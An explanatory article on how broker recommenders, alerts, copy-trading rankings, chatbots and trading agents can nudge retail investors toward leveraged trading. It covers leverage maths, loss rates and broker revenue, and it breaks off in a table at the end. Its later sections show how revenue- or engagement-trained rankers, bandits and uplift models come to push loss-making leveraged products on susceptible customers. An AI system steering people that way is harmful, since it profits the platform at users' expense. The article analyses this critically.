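# AI recommendation systems that nudge retail investors toward leveraged trading

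## What is a nudge toward leverage, and what kinds of system give one?

A nudge toward leverage is any choice in a broker's software that makes a leveraged trade more likely, or makes its leverage higher, while leaving the customer free to do something else. Leverage lets a customer take a position several times larger than the money in the account. Many online brokers offer it to retail investors (private individuals who trade with their own money), who can now trade shares, currencies and crypto from a phone. The software picks which assets appear on the customer's screen, which alerts reach the phone and which settings an order form opens with.

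In a simple case, a customer who wasn't thinking about a company gets a phone notification that reads "$HRI shares up over 5.0%", where HRI is the company's stock ticker. The customer taps it, and the broker's app opens with an order form that already shows an amount to invest and leverage of 10:1. Within a minute of the notification, the customer presses "buy".

The message and the pre-filled form in this case both come from real apps, but not from the same one. The message is one of more than 20 million that a single broker sent in 2017 and early 2018. *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2020) analyses that broker's trading records. The broker's customers chose the leverage on each trade themselves. The pre-filled form comes from *Gaming trading* (2022), research by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British brokers. It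 describes apps that sometimes set leverage high by default. When the FCA reviewed 12 trading-app firms in 2025, it found few features of this kind and none that it thought likely to do harm, although some apps still switched notifications on by default.

### Leverage and the products that carry it

Leverage is market exposure divided by the investor's own money. At 10:1, an investor controls a £1,000 position by setting aside £100, called the margin. Gains and losses grow in proportion, so at 2:1 a 1% fall in the asset loses the investor 2% of their own money.

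A retail investor can get leverage in several ways:

- Buying on margin means borrowing from the broker to buy shares. Someone who puts in $5,000 and borrows another $5,000 has leverage of 2:1.
- A contract for difference (CFD) is a contract with a broker that pays the change in an asset's price between opening and closing. The investor never owns the asset. At 5:1, £100 of margin gains or loses £50 when the price moves by 10%.
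- An option gives the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price by a set date. A premium of £3 might buy the right to purchase a £100 share at today's price for the next month. If the share has not risen by then, the whole £3 is gone.
- A perpetual future is a leveraged contract on an asset's price with no expiry date, common in crypto trading. At 20:1, $500 of margin supports a $10,000 position in bitcoin.
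- A leveraged fund trades like an ordinary share but multiplies the daily move of an index. A "2x" fund aims to gain 2% on a day when the index gains 1%, and to lose 2% when it loses 1%.

Customers usually choose how much leverage to use when they trade a CFD or a perpetual future, but options and leveraged funds have leverage built in. An app can therefore nudge people toward leverage without changing any leverage setting, just by putting a 2x fund at the top of a list.

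### Nudges, games and deceptive design

The word "nudge" comes from behavioural economics, where Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised it in 2008. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) gives the original definition of a nudge as a feature of the setting in which people choose that leaves every option open and helps them decide better than they otherwise would. The standard example is a school cafeteria that arranges its food so that pupils eat more healthily. Under this definition, a high default for leverage is a nudge only if high leverage is good for the customer. Later definitions of "digital nudging" mostly require only that an interface guides behaviour, and Jesse and Jannach observe that companies often use such designs for their own ends, as when airline websites steer passengers toward extras they do not need. The looser definition is more useful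 for trading apps because people disagree about whether the customer benefits.

A recommender is any system that selects or ranks what a user sees, from a fixed rule to a learned model. Every recommender nudges in the looser sense. Jesse and Jannach point out that a recommender normally shows only some of the options, which hides the rest, and has to put those it shows in some order, which favours whatever comes first. The designer can choose which options to favour, but no layout is neutral. Suppose a broker offers 3,000 stocks and a phone screen has room for ten. Alphabetical order favours companies whose names begin with A, sorting by the day's largest price move favours volatile stocks, and sorting by number of trades favours stocks already popular with other customers.

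Regulators use the broader term "digital engagement practice" for design features meant to engage investors. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of market regulators, surveyed its members and found no agreed definition (IOSCO, 2025). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists behavioural prompts, marketing that differs between customers and game-like features. The European Securities and Markets Authority also includes the analytical tools behind such features, and it covers designs that engage investors "intentionally or unintentionally". Including unintentional engagement matters for learned systems, because a ranking model can come to favour volatile or leveraged products without anyone intending it. The term does not imply wrongdoing. IOSCO credits these practices with drawing younger people into investing and helping them learn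 about it, but warns that they can also push people into trading too often or into riskier products.

Gamification is a narrower term that means using game elements, such as points, badges and prize draws, outside games. In its 2022 research, the FCA found apps that showed falling confetti after a trade and leaderboards that ranked customers by the rewards they had collected.

Deceptive design, which some regulators call "dark patterns", misleads or obstructs people. The FCA calls the obstructive kind "sludge", meaning excessive friction that stops consumers from acting in their own interest. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) compares digital engagement practices with "online choice architecture", which Britain's competition and data-protection authorities have been investigating across the wider internet.

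Nudges, gamification and deception overlap only partly. A truthful alert about a 5% rise is a nudge but is neither game-like nor deceptive. Confetti is gamification, but it doesn't deceive anyone. A default leverage of 10:1 is a nudge that becomes deceptive if the form conceals what the setting does or hides the control that lowers it. A ban on deception would therefore leave a good deal of steering in place.

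### A ladder of systems

The systems that do this steering range from a one-line rule to software that trades by itself.

| System | Data it uses | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule alert | Market prices, sometimes the customer's holdings or watchlist | When to send a message, and about which asset |
| Popularity list | Price moves, or the trades and page views of all customers | Which assets head a list that everyone sees |
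| Copy-trading ranking | Other users' past returns, risk and number of followers | Which traders to offer as people to copy |
| Personalised model | One customer's taps, searches and trades, set against those of other customers | Which asset, message or offer this customer sees, and when |
| Chatbot | The customer's questions, plus any market or account data within its reach | What to answer, including which products to mention |
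| Trading agent | The customer's instructions, market data and access to the account | Which orders to place, how large, and with what leverage |

The alerts that Arnold and colleagues studied show how simple the most basic of these systems can be. The broker sent standard messages about large one-day price moves, runs of several days in one direction, and company earnings dates. Judging by the smallest moves in the data, the thresholds appear to have been 3% for a daily change and 15% for a run. The messages contained only public information. For each price-change event, the broker messaged an average of just over 2,000 of the roughly 244,000 people in the sample. It chose those recipients, possibly not at random, so "fixed rule" describes the wording and the trigger better than the targeting.

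Popularity lists and lists ranked by price movement use data about the crowd or the market, and everyone sees the same list. The FCA found lists of the stocks with the largest moves over the previous 24 hours, and lists that flashed red and green as prices changed. In copy trading, the customer chooses a person from a ranking instead of an asset, and the app automatically repeats that person's trades in the customer's account. If that person uses leverage, the customer can end up with it too, without opening an order form. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) criticises the ranking at eToro, a large copy-trading broker, as opaque.

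A personalised model shows different customers different things in the same app. The SEC asked about such models in 2021. Its request for comment covered tools that build and adapt engagement features based on investors' observable behaviour, as Potomac Law's *SEC Seeks Comment on Digital Customer Engagement Practices Including Gamification* explains. The SEC noted that firms may use the same tools to measure how well a feature gets people to open accounts, spend longer in the app or trade more, according to the legal blog Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation (2021). A firm that trains its model on those measures gives it an engagement objective, a target based on activity such as clicks or trades. The request does not show how many brokers use the tools this way.

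Chatbots are already a common source of investment help. Among UK investors aged 18 to 40, 56% trust AI tools to help with investing and 29% trust social media influencers, according to FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* (2026). Most of these tools are not connected to a broker. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose ones, as it explains in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* (2026), but a tool that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. Robinhood and other brokers began to support trading agents in 2026. An agent can choose the trade, whereas every other system in the table influences what a customer sees or whom a customer copies.

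Researchers know most about the simplest of these systems. Arnold and colleagues used account records to study standard alerts, and in 2024 the FCA published an online experiment with push notifications and a points-and-prize draw. Researchers have also studied lists of big movers and copy trading. Neither the alert study nor the FCA's experiment was designed to test a personalised model, a chatbot or an agent. Personalised models are hard for outsiders to study because the broker holds both the model and the data. The FCA has begun studying chatbots and agents through surveys, including one from April 2026 on how consumers' attitudes change as AI tools move from supporting decisions to acting on people's behalf. These surveys can record trust and reported use, but they can't show whether anyone ended up with more leverage. A result about a standard push message may not apply to a model that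 learns which customers respond to which message, though better targeting is unlikely to weaken the effect.

### Brokers that do not advise

Most of this nudging happens on execution-only platforms, brokers that carry out customers' orders without giving personal advice. An adviser, by contrast, has to ask what the client's money is for. Feng and colleagues describe how even an automated adviser, or robo-adviser, typically begins with a questionnaire about goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk, then builds a portfolio to match and rebalances it as markets move. Advisers can still treat clients badly, and they list familiar abuses, such as encouraging excessive trading to earn commission.

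An execution-only broker mostly does not have to check whether a product suits the customer. For complex products, British rules require an appropriateness test, which checks whether the customer has the knowledge or experience to understand the risks. A customer can pass by knowing how a contract for difference (CFD) works, even if a CFD is a poor fit for their savings. The FCA found in its 2025 review that some trading-app firms did not have robust tests. Of the 27 firms that answered its survey, eight offered CFDs, seven offered options and three offered futures.

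Platforms that don't give advice can still make recommendations in the everyday sense. The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) found that 21% of users of Britain's more traditional investment platforms have invested based on a platform's recommendation or "best-buy" list. Whether a list or an alert can count as a recommendation in law is a separate question.

### Who uses trading apps

That survey also has the most recent official figures for Britain, from interviews between February and June 2024. It separates trading apps, which offer shares alongside products such as crypto and CFDs, from traditional platforms for funds, shares and bonds. About 1.6 million people, or 3% of adults, used a trading app, including 5% of men and 1% of women. They were younger and had less money than users of the traditional platforms. Almost half were under 35, and 32% had less than £10,000 to invest,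 compared with 10% on the traditional platforms.

Few of these trading-app users were interested in leverage. In the previous 12 months, 6% had bought or sold CFDs on their platform, 8% had traded currencies or commodities, and 20% had traded crypto, which people can also buy without leverage. Only 7% had considered access to leveraged trading when they chose their app, and 11% had used copy trading or a similar social feature. These percentages come from 240 respondents, so the CFD figure represents about 14 people and could easily be off by a few points.

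American figures suggest that leverage is more widespread there, although the surveys ask different questions of different groups. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025), in *Investors in the United States*, surveyed 2,861 people with investments outside retirement accounts, a group that makes up about a third of US adults. Of these investors, 46% trade through a mobile app. The age pattern is steep:

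| Age | Trade by mobile app | Have traded options | Have bought on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 80% | 43% | 22% |
| 35 to 54 | 61% | 24% | 11% |
| 55 and over | 19% | 10% | 4% |

Younger investors may simply want options and margin, so the table does not show that apps cause them to use either. But their stated attitudes to risk are hard to reconcile. Only 15% of under-35s are willing to take substantial risks, down from 24% in 2021, yet 62% feel they need to take big risks to reach their financial goals. Across all ages, 33% of investors do not know whether their account allows options trading, and 43% say it does.

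## What does leverage do to a small investor's money?

The more leverage an investor uses, the smaller the price move against them that wipes out their money. A customer who puts up £500 of margin for a £10,000 CFD on a major stock index has leverage of 20:1. If the index falls 5%, the position loses £500, the whole deposit. Someone who had bought £500 of the index without leverage would have lost £25.

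In Britain the broker normally closes the position before that. The FCA's *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2019) caps leverage on major indices at 20:1 and requires the broker to close the position once the customer's equity, meaning the margin plus or minus any running profit or loss, drops below half the required margin. This customer reaches that point after the index falls about 2.5%, with £250 left. Closing the position protects the remaining £250 but makes the loss final. If the index falls 2.5% on Tuesday and recovers by Friday, the CFD customer has still lost half the deposit, a loss that someone who owned the index outright would have recovered.

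Falls of 2.5% are common. Peters and Adamou (2011), in *Leverage efficiency*, put the volatility of the American S&P 500 index at 15.7% a year, or about 1% a day. If daily moves followed a bell curve with that volatility and no trend, the chance of hitting the close-out level would be about 40% within ten trading days and nearly 60% within a month. A customer who put up £2,000 for the same £10,000 position, for leverage of 5:1, could withstand a fall of about 17.5% before being closed out.

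Markets sometimes jump further than a bell curve predicts. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell 20.47% in one day. A broker only has to close a position "as soon as market conditions allow", which in such a crash may be too late. That day's fall would have turned a £500 deposit at 20:1 into a debt of about £1,550. Under Britain's negative-balance protection, retail customers can now lose no more than the money in their CFD account, and the broker absorbs the rest. The FCA estimates that its protections for retail clients, including this one, stop nearly 400,000 people a year from risking more than their original stake. Customers give up these protections if they claim to be professional clients, which some firms press them to do.

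### Costs grow with the position

The broker's spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices, applies to the whole position, not just the margin. If opening and closing a trade costs 0.1% of the position, the customer with £500 at 20:1 pays £10, or 2% of the deposit. Ten such trades cost a fifth of the deposit even if the index doesn't move. Without leverage, the customer would pay 50p a trade.

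Holding a leveraged position also costs money, because the customer is in effect borrowing most of its value. At an illustrative interest rate of 6% a year, keeping the £10,000 position open for a week costs about £11.50, another 2.3% of the deposit.

### Why more leverage can mean less growth

If an index rises 10% and then falls 10%, £100 invested without leverage grows to £110 and then falls to £99. If the leverage is reset after the first move, the same £100 grows to £120 and then falls to £96 at 2:1, and grows to £150 and then falls to £75 at 5:1. The losses of 1%, 4% and 25% grow with the square of the leverage, while the average return grows only in proportion to it.

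The same thing happens over the long run. For an investor who holds leverage constant at L, Peters and Adamou give a formula that amounts to:

**growth above the financing rate ≈ L×m − L²s²/2**

Here m is the asset's average yearly return above the cost of borrowing, and s is its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly returns. Growth peaks when L equals m/s² and is back to zero at twice that level. The mathematics is old: Peters and Adamou credit John Kelly, who worked on repeated bets in 1956, and the economist Robert Merton, who derived the peak in this form in 1969. With m at 5% and s at 20%, plausible round numbers for a stock index, the formula gives:

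| Leverage | Average return (L×m) | Loss to volatility (L²s²/2) | Long-run growth above financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| 1.25:1 | 6.25% | 3.125% | 3.125% |
| 2:1 | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 2.5:1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 5:1 | 25% | 50% | −25% |
| 10:1 | 50% | 200% | −150% |

These rates are continuously compounded, so they can go below −100%. At −25%, a typical investor ends the year with 78% of what they would have had in cash, and at −150% they end it with 22%. For 20:1 leverage to be the best choice, the asset would have to beat the cost of borrowing by 80% a year.

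The formula assumes that prices move in small random steps, with no jumps, and that m and s never change. It also assumes that the investor trades continuously to keep leverage at L, pays nothing to trade, borrows and lends at the same rate, and neither adds nor withdraws money. A 2x fund that resets its leverage every day comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a CFD customer usually doesn't. After a 1% fall, the customer in the first example has £400 supporting a £9,900 position, so leverage has risen to almost 25:1 without any action by the customer. For someone who trades like this for a few hours at a time, close-outs and costs are a greater danger than the long-run effect the formula describes.

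Peters and Adamou also tested the idea on daily S&P 500 prices from August 1955 to March 2017, using different levels of leverage. The best level was 1.17 without costs. It fell to 1.00, meaning no leverage, once they charged more for borrowing than they paid on deposits and took 0.2% off every rebalancing trade. Any investor at 4.89 or above would have lost everything on a single day in October 1987. The 1.17 is a rough estimate, because their own error formula gives a standard error of about 0.8 even with six decades of prices. That leaves room for 2:1 to be the best choice, but rules out 5:1.

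### Average and typical outcomes

Most leveraged investors can lose money even when the average outcome looks good. Suppose four investors each start with £100 and use 5:1 leverage in each of two periods, and the asset is equally likely to rise or fall 10% in each period. If each investor meets a different one of the four possible sequences, they end with £225, £75, £75 and £25. The average is still £100, but three of the four have lost money.

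The gap between the average and the median outcome widens over longer periods. Under the formula's assumptions, with the same m and s, ten years at 5:1 gives an average outcome 12 times as large as cash would have given, because a few investors make very large gains. The median investor ends up with 8% of what cash would have given, and only about one in five does better than cash.

Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, argues that the average over many parallel investors is the wrong guide for a single person, who lives through only one sequence of gains and losses. Anyone who ranks choices by average return will want as much leverage as possible whenever the investment's expected return exceeds the borrowing rate. Maximising long-run growth is mathematically the same as assuming one particular attitude to risk, which economists call logarithmic utility, and people may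 reasonably be more or less cautious than that. Peters accepts that personal preferences matter and offers the growth rate as a starting point.

### How many retail traders lose

Most players can lose even in a game that is fair on average, so readers need to consider the total amount lost along with the loss rate. Loss rates also depend on who is counted and for how long.

CFDs have the most standardised figures. British brokers must publish the share of their retail accounts that lost money over the previous 12 months and update it every three months. An account counts as losing if its combined realised and unrealised results on CFDs and similar products are negative after all fees. *How Many Traders Lose Money?*, a 2026 tally by the broker-comparison site BrokerRank, collected such disclosures from 49 brokers regulated in Britain or the EU. The mean share of losing accounts was 71.1%,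 and individual brokers ranged from 51% to 82%. The mean appears to be unweighted, so a small broker may count as much as a large one.

In 2018, while preparing the EU's limits on CFDs, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reported that 74–89% of retail accounts typically lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per investor. These figures came from separate analyses by national regulators, so today's lower figure is weak evidence that customers now do better.

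CFD customers lose money as a group. *Risky business* (2026), a report by the Australian financial regulator ASIC, states that 133,674 retail clients lost money on CFDs in the year to June 2024. Net losses came to more than A$458 million, including A$73 million in fees. German investors in turbo certificates, which are leveraged products similar to CFDs, did about as badly. *BaFin Reports 74% of German Retail Turbo Traders Lost Money, €3.4B Gone* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the German regulator found that 74.2% of them lost money between 2019 and 2023. Among frequent traders, the figure was 91%.

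Some figures are much lower. The American broker Interactive Brokers reports that 54.47% of its 23,358 retail currency accounts were unprofitable in the second quarter of 2026, after commissions. That figure covers one broker's customers over three months instead of twelve, so costs had less time to build up.

India has the largest body of account data. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), a study by two officials at the country's market regulator, used records from 15 brokers that serve about 90% of the individuals who trade share and index derivatives. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of these 7.9 million people lost money after costs. Before costs, 82.1% lost money, so fees and taxes turned a gain into a loss for about one trader in eighteen. Together these traders lost ₹917 billion, an average of about ₹117,000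 each. Roughly three-quarters of the traders whose incomes are known declared less than ₹500,000 a year.

The loss rate was down from 90.9% the year before, but Patankar and Rath warn against reading this as progress, because a fifth of the traders had left the market. Over the two years combined, the loss rate was 91.0%.

In the latest year, 87.7% of options traders lost money, compared with about 66% of futures traders, and 93% of all the individuals traded only options. Much of this options trading is very short-term, with 59% of turnover in index options taking place on the day the contract expired, when a small move in the index can multiply the option's price or wipe it out. Futures traders who lost money tended to lose heavily. Over two years, the average result in futures was a loss of ₹197,000 per person, larger than the ₹153,000 loss in options because futures positions are larger.

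Before costs, one trader's loss on a derivative is roughly another's gain. In India the main winners were firms trading with their own money, which made about ₹445 billion before costs in the latest year. Nearly all of that went to firms that used trading algorithms.

### Why American option buyers lose

In *Losing is Optional*, De Silva, So and Smith (2022) studied option trades around companies' earnings announcements, when share prices often jump. The trades took place on two Nasdaq exchanges between 2010 and early 2021 and made up about a quarter of all US option volume. Small customers lost 5–9% of the money they put into options around an average announcement, and 10–14% when the market expected an unusually large move. Their losses over the period totaled about $3 billion. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier Dutch study in which retail investors lost an average of 1.81% a month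 on options.

Much of the loss comes from the price of the options. Before a big announcement, options cost so much that even a large jump in the share price often doesn't cover their cost. The spreads are also wide. When the market expected a large move, half the spread alone took about 9% of the investment. Many customers then kept their options after the announcement, while the options continued to lose value. Market makers, the firms that quote prices to buy and sell, took most of the other side of these trades. Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya, in a 2022 paper that de Silva and colleagues cite, also found that market makers appear to earn substantial profits from retail option orders.

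The buying was concentrated in companies that had been in the news before the announcement, and de Silva and colleagues conclude that attention drives much of it. This matters for trading apps because some send alerts about earnings dates, as the broker in Arnold and colleagues' study did. These alerts reach customers just when options are most expensive. But the American data do not record who received an alert, and none of the loss rates above separates customers whom an app had nudged from those who would have traded anyway.

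### When leverage can make sense

Leverage can reduce risk when an investor uses it to hedge. Suppose someone has £10,000 in an index fund and is worried about the next three months but doesn't want to sell. With £500 of margin, they can open a CFD that gains when the index falls. If the index fell 10%, the fund would lose £1,000 and the CFD would gain about £1,000. They need spare cash, though, because otherwise the broker would close the hedge if the index rose about 2.5%.

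Published loss rates are unfair to hedgers. The British calculation leaves out other investments, so a hedger whose fund rose by more than the CFD lost still counts as a loser. There are probably too few hedgers to change the loss rates much. In India, 35% of the people who traded derivatives over the two years owned no shares or share funds at the end of the period, and 78% held less than ₹100,000 worth.

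Young savers have a different argument for modest leverage. A 25-year-old with £10,000 invested may expect to save another £200,000 over a career. Borrowing to hold £20,000 of shares exposes only a small part of that total to the market, and even after losing the whole £10,000, the saver would have most of their saving still to come. The growth formula doesn't account for this because it assumes no new deposits. Peters mentions Kelly's example of a gambler who receives a fresh dollar to bet every week. This gambler should maximise the average return, because no loss can exceed that week's dollar. A saver is somewhere between this gambler and an investor who makes no new deposits. The argument supports something like 2:1 in a diversified fund with cheap borrowing, and it weakens if the saver could lose their job in the same crash. The right amount also depends heavily on the inputs. Setting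 m to 8% and s to 16% raises the formula's best leverage from 1.25 to about 3.

Some people also trade because they enjoy it, and may be content to pay for the excitement. The American option data fit this only partly. Thrill-seekers would probably buy cheap, short-dated options that are unlikely to pay off, but de Silva and colleagues found that before big announcements retail investors mostly bought options priced close to the current share price, and bought long-dated ones as readily as short-dated ones. Traders might accept a small loss as the price of a hobby, but some losses were much larger. Of the 11.2 million Indians who lost money over the two years, 4.6 million lost ₹10,000 or less, and about 438,000 lost more than ₹1 million each.

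## Why would a platform's algorithms favour leveraged products?

A broker usually earns more from a customer who uses leverage than from one with the same savings who doesn't. A recommender trained to increase revenue, or a measure that tends to rise with it, such as the number of trades, can therefore come to favour leveraged products.

### How leverage raises a broker's income

The trading costs that grow with a customer's leverage are income for the broker. At 10:1 leverage, a broker that charges a spread or a percentage commission earns ten times as much from the same savings as it would without leverage.

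The broker also earns interest on what it lends. A customer who puts £1,000 into a position at 10:1 borrows the other £9,000. If the broker charges three percentage points more for that money than it pays for it, it earns £270 over a year, more than a quarter of what the customer put in. CFD brokers collect this as an overnight charge, and share brokers collect it as interest on margin loans. Some brokers make it easy to start borrowing. The American broker Robinhood states in its annual report for 2025 that subscribers to its Gold plan pay no interest on the first $1,000 they borrow.

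Robinhood charges no commission on share trades, and relies partly on payment for order flow instead. Market makers profit from the gap between buying and selling prices, and they pay the broker for sending them customers' orders. They generally pay more for options orders than for share orders, because spreads on options are wider. Robinhood (2026) reported this revenue for the three months to June 2026:

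| Source | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Net interest | $389m | 30% |
| Options | $342m | 26% |
| Event contracts (bets on outcomes such as elections and matches) | $156m | 12% |
| Shares | $129m | 10% |
| Crypto | $100m | 8% |
| Other trading | $49m | 4% |
| Subscriptions and other | $143m | 11% |
| Total | $1,308m | |

On a rough estimate from the same results, Robinhood earned about eleven times as much from options as from shares for each dollar traded. It earned about 44 cents on each of the 774 million option contracts that customers traded, and about $1.35 for every $10,000 of the $956 billion of shares they traded. If a typical contract cost $300, options earned almost $15 for every $10,000 traded. The $300 is a guess, and the revenue figures may include some fees besides payment for order flow. Options also expire, so a customer who wants to keep the same bet going has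 to buy again.

Options alone bring in a quarter of Robinhood's revenue. Margin lending brings in more, but Robinhood doesn't report that income separately from other interest. Over the year, outstanding margin loans more than doubled to $21.6 billion, but net interest revenue rose only 9%, partly because short-term interest rates fell. In February 2026 Robinhood changed a savings programme so that customers' uninvested cash could fund more margin loans. Total revenue reached a record $1.424 billion in the third quarter, as growth in options and event contracts made up for a 55% fall in crypto trading revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026).

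Some of a platform's income doesn't depend on leverage. The FCA's 2025 review of trading apps found that firms also earn money from subscriptions and from interest on customers' cash. Robinhood charges 0.25% a year for managed portfolios, so a customer with $10,000 in one pays $25 a year, which is as much as Robinhood would earn from 57 option contracts, or about one a week. A company that relied on management fees would have good reason to steer customers away from products that might empty their accounts. But Robinhood's managed portfolios hold nearly $2 billion, which at that rate brings in about $5 million a year, while options bring in $342 million in a single quarter.

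CFD brokers have another possible conflict of interest. The broker is the other party to the contract, so it gains whatever the customer loses, unless it has hedged by taking a matching position elsewhere. The accounts of Plus500, a CFD broker listed in London, suggest that these brokers earn far more from charges than from customers' losing bets. Plus500's *Preliminary Unaudited Results for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026) reported $739.4 million in income from customer charges, mainly spreads and overnight financing. The company lost $9.8 million on customers' positions that year, after gaining $44.0 million in 2024, and expects these gains and losses to be "broadly neutral over time".

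Figures for the first half of 2026 in AJ Bell's *Plus500 backs guidance as posts record sales after "outstanding" half* (2026) imply that Plus500 lost another $19 million or so on its customers' positions. Over two and a half years, it made about $15 million from those positions and nearly $1.9 billion from what it charged customers. It therefore has much more to gain from customers taking larger positions and trading more often than from their guessing the wrong direction. But Plus500 is only one broker, and a firm that hedges less, or whose customers all tend to bet the same way, could depend much more on customers' losses.

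### From revenue to ranking

Suppose an app's home screen has room for five suggestions. A typical learned recommender fills them like this:

1. **Candidates.** The system starts with the thousands of assets that the broker offers and cuts them to a few hundred using quick rules, such as "recently viewed" or "moved more than 5% today". It also removes products that the customer may not trade. Robinhood, for example, reviews customers' experience and objectives before it lets them trade options.
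2. **Prediction.** A model trained on past behaviour estimates how this customer would respond to each candidate. It might estimate the chance of a tap, the chance of a trade or the revenue that would follow.
3. **Score.** A formula turns those predictions into one number for each candidate.
4. **Ranking.** The five candidates with the highest scores go on the screen, sometimes with a rule that stops them all being of the same kind.
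5. **Retraining.** The system records what the customer did, and engineers use the records to train the next version of the model.

The formula in step 3 matters most for the customer, because a model that predicts behaviour perfectly can still produce a harmful ranking if the score rewards behaviour that harms people. The system can favour leveraged products even if the word "leverage" appears nowhere in it. If leveraged positions bring in more revenue, a model that predicts revenue will give high scores to products with the features that distinguish those positions, such as volatile prices or short expiry dates.

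This invented example has two candidates for one place on the screen. "Welfare" means what the trade is worth to the customer, after all charges, judged by their own considered goals.

| | Index fund | Leveraged position |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the customer trades | 4% | 3% |
| Broker's revenue from the trade | 10p | £4 |
| Customer's welfare from the trade | +£2 | −£12 |
| Trades over the next month by someone who accepts | 1 | 6 |
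| **Expected trades per showing** | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| **Expected revenue per showing** | 0.4p | 12p |
| **Expected welfare per showing** | +8p | −36p |

The system shows the fund if it ranks products by the chance of an immediate response. Ranking by expected revenue favours the leveraged position, which is expected to earn the broker 12p per showing, compared with 0.4p for the fund. Ranking by the number of trades over the next month also favours the leveraged position, though that target might sound harmless to the engineers who choose it. Over a million showings, replacing the fund with the leveraged position earns the broker an extra £116,000 and leaves customers £440,000 worse off.

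Making the fund more attractive would not change the ranking by revenue, because even if every customer who saw the fund bought it, it would earn 10p per showing, less than the leveraged position's 12p. The leveraged position would rank above the fund until fewer than one customer in a thousand accepted it.

Ranking by taps isn't reliably safe either. The fund ranks first only because it is slightly more popular in this example, and a volatile asset might well attract more taps. A personalised model would also pick out the customers whose chance of taking the leveraged position is well above 3%. These may include both experienced hedgers and people trying to win back last week's losses, and a score based on revenue wouldn't distinguish between them.

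### Choosing whom to notify, and when

A recommender that sends notifications has to choose the recipient and the time as well as the asset. Online marketers often make these choices with bandit methods, which test messages while sending them. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. A gambler facing several machines has to divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

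Suppose an app has three messages: a weekly summary of the customer's portfolio, a tip about regular saving, and an alert that a volatile share has moved 8%. At first it sends each to a third of its customers. If 1% of customers trade after the summary, 0.5% after the tip and 3% after the alert, the app switches most customers to the alert. It keeps sending the other messages to a few customers in case the response rates change. A contextual bandit does this separately for different situations, so it might find that one customer responds to alerts on the train home and another responds just after a loss.

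The results depend on how long after a message the system measures success. If it counts trades made within an hour, a leveraged trade at 10:15 on Monday is a success, even if the broker closes the position at a loss on Thursday.

Uplift modelling estimates how much difference a message makes. The broker withholds the message from a random group of customers, compares them with those who received it, and trains a model to predict the difference for each person. Suppose an alert raises Priya's chance of trading today from 30% to 31% and Tom's from 2% to 8%. A broker using a model that predicts who will trade after an alert would choose Priya, but one using an uplift model would choose Tom, because the alert raises his chance by six percentage points and hers by only one.

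An alert to Priya is mostly wasted for the broker, but Tom would almost certainly have left his money alone that day without one. Uplift modelling is designed to find people like him, who trade because of an alert. The broker could also use the random comparison group to check whether the alerts leave customers poorer, by comparing account balances as well as trades.

### How training data can drift toward leverage

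Retraining a recommendation system can magnify a small initial tilt toward leverage, because people who use leverage tend to trade more and so produce more data. Plus500's 242,440 active customers made about 69 million trades in 2025, an average of 285 each. A few very busy accounts probably raise that average, but someone who buys an index fund once a month makes only 12 trades a year.

If a platform has 900 savers who trade once a month and 100 leveraged customers who trade 20 times a month, the leveraged customers are 10% of the total but make 2,000 of the 2,900 monthly trades, or 69%. If every trade counts equally in training, the model's predictions will mostly reflect how leveraged customers behave. The recommender then offers leveraged products to more of the savers. Each saver who takes one up and starts trading 20 times a month further increases the leveraged customers' share of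 trades.

Meanwhile, the customers with the worst outcomes disappear from the data. Suppose 40 of the 100 leveraged customers lose everything within six months and stop trading. If engineers train the next model on only the most recent month's activity, the data will leave out those 40 people. The other 60 have been luckier or more careful, so leveraged trading looks safer than it was. The next model also has little evidence that customers would trade the products the app rarely shows, because few of them get the chance.

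Engineers can deal with all of this by giving each customer equal weight, keeping closed accounts in the data and showing some items at random. Brokers don't generally publish whether they do so. The loop is a risk that follows from how learned recommenders work, but a particular broker's system may not have it.

### When engagement is a bad guide to what people want

Even a broker that ignored revenue and tried only to give customers what they wanted could misjudge what that was. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why with a mathematical model of media platforms such as social networks. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would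 take the bowl away.

Their user has two "selves". An impulsive self reacts to each item immediately, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise a reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The model uses four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
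- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which they call "moreishness".

For a user who visits the platform, the averages are:

**session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)**

**net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)**

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the user is glad of. The second covers the overrun, when the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. Every item in the overrun lengthens the session and costs the user *W*. With *W* at 1, *v* at 1.5 and *q* at 0.8, the formulas give:

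| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

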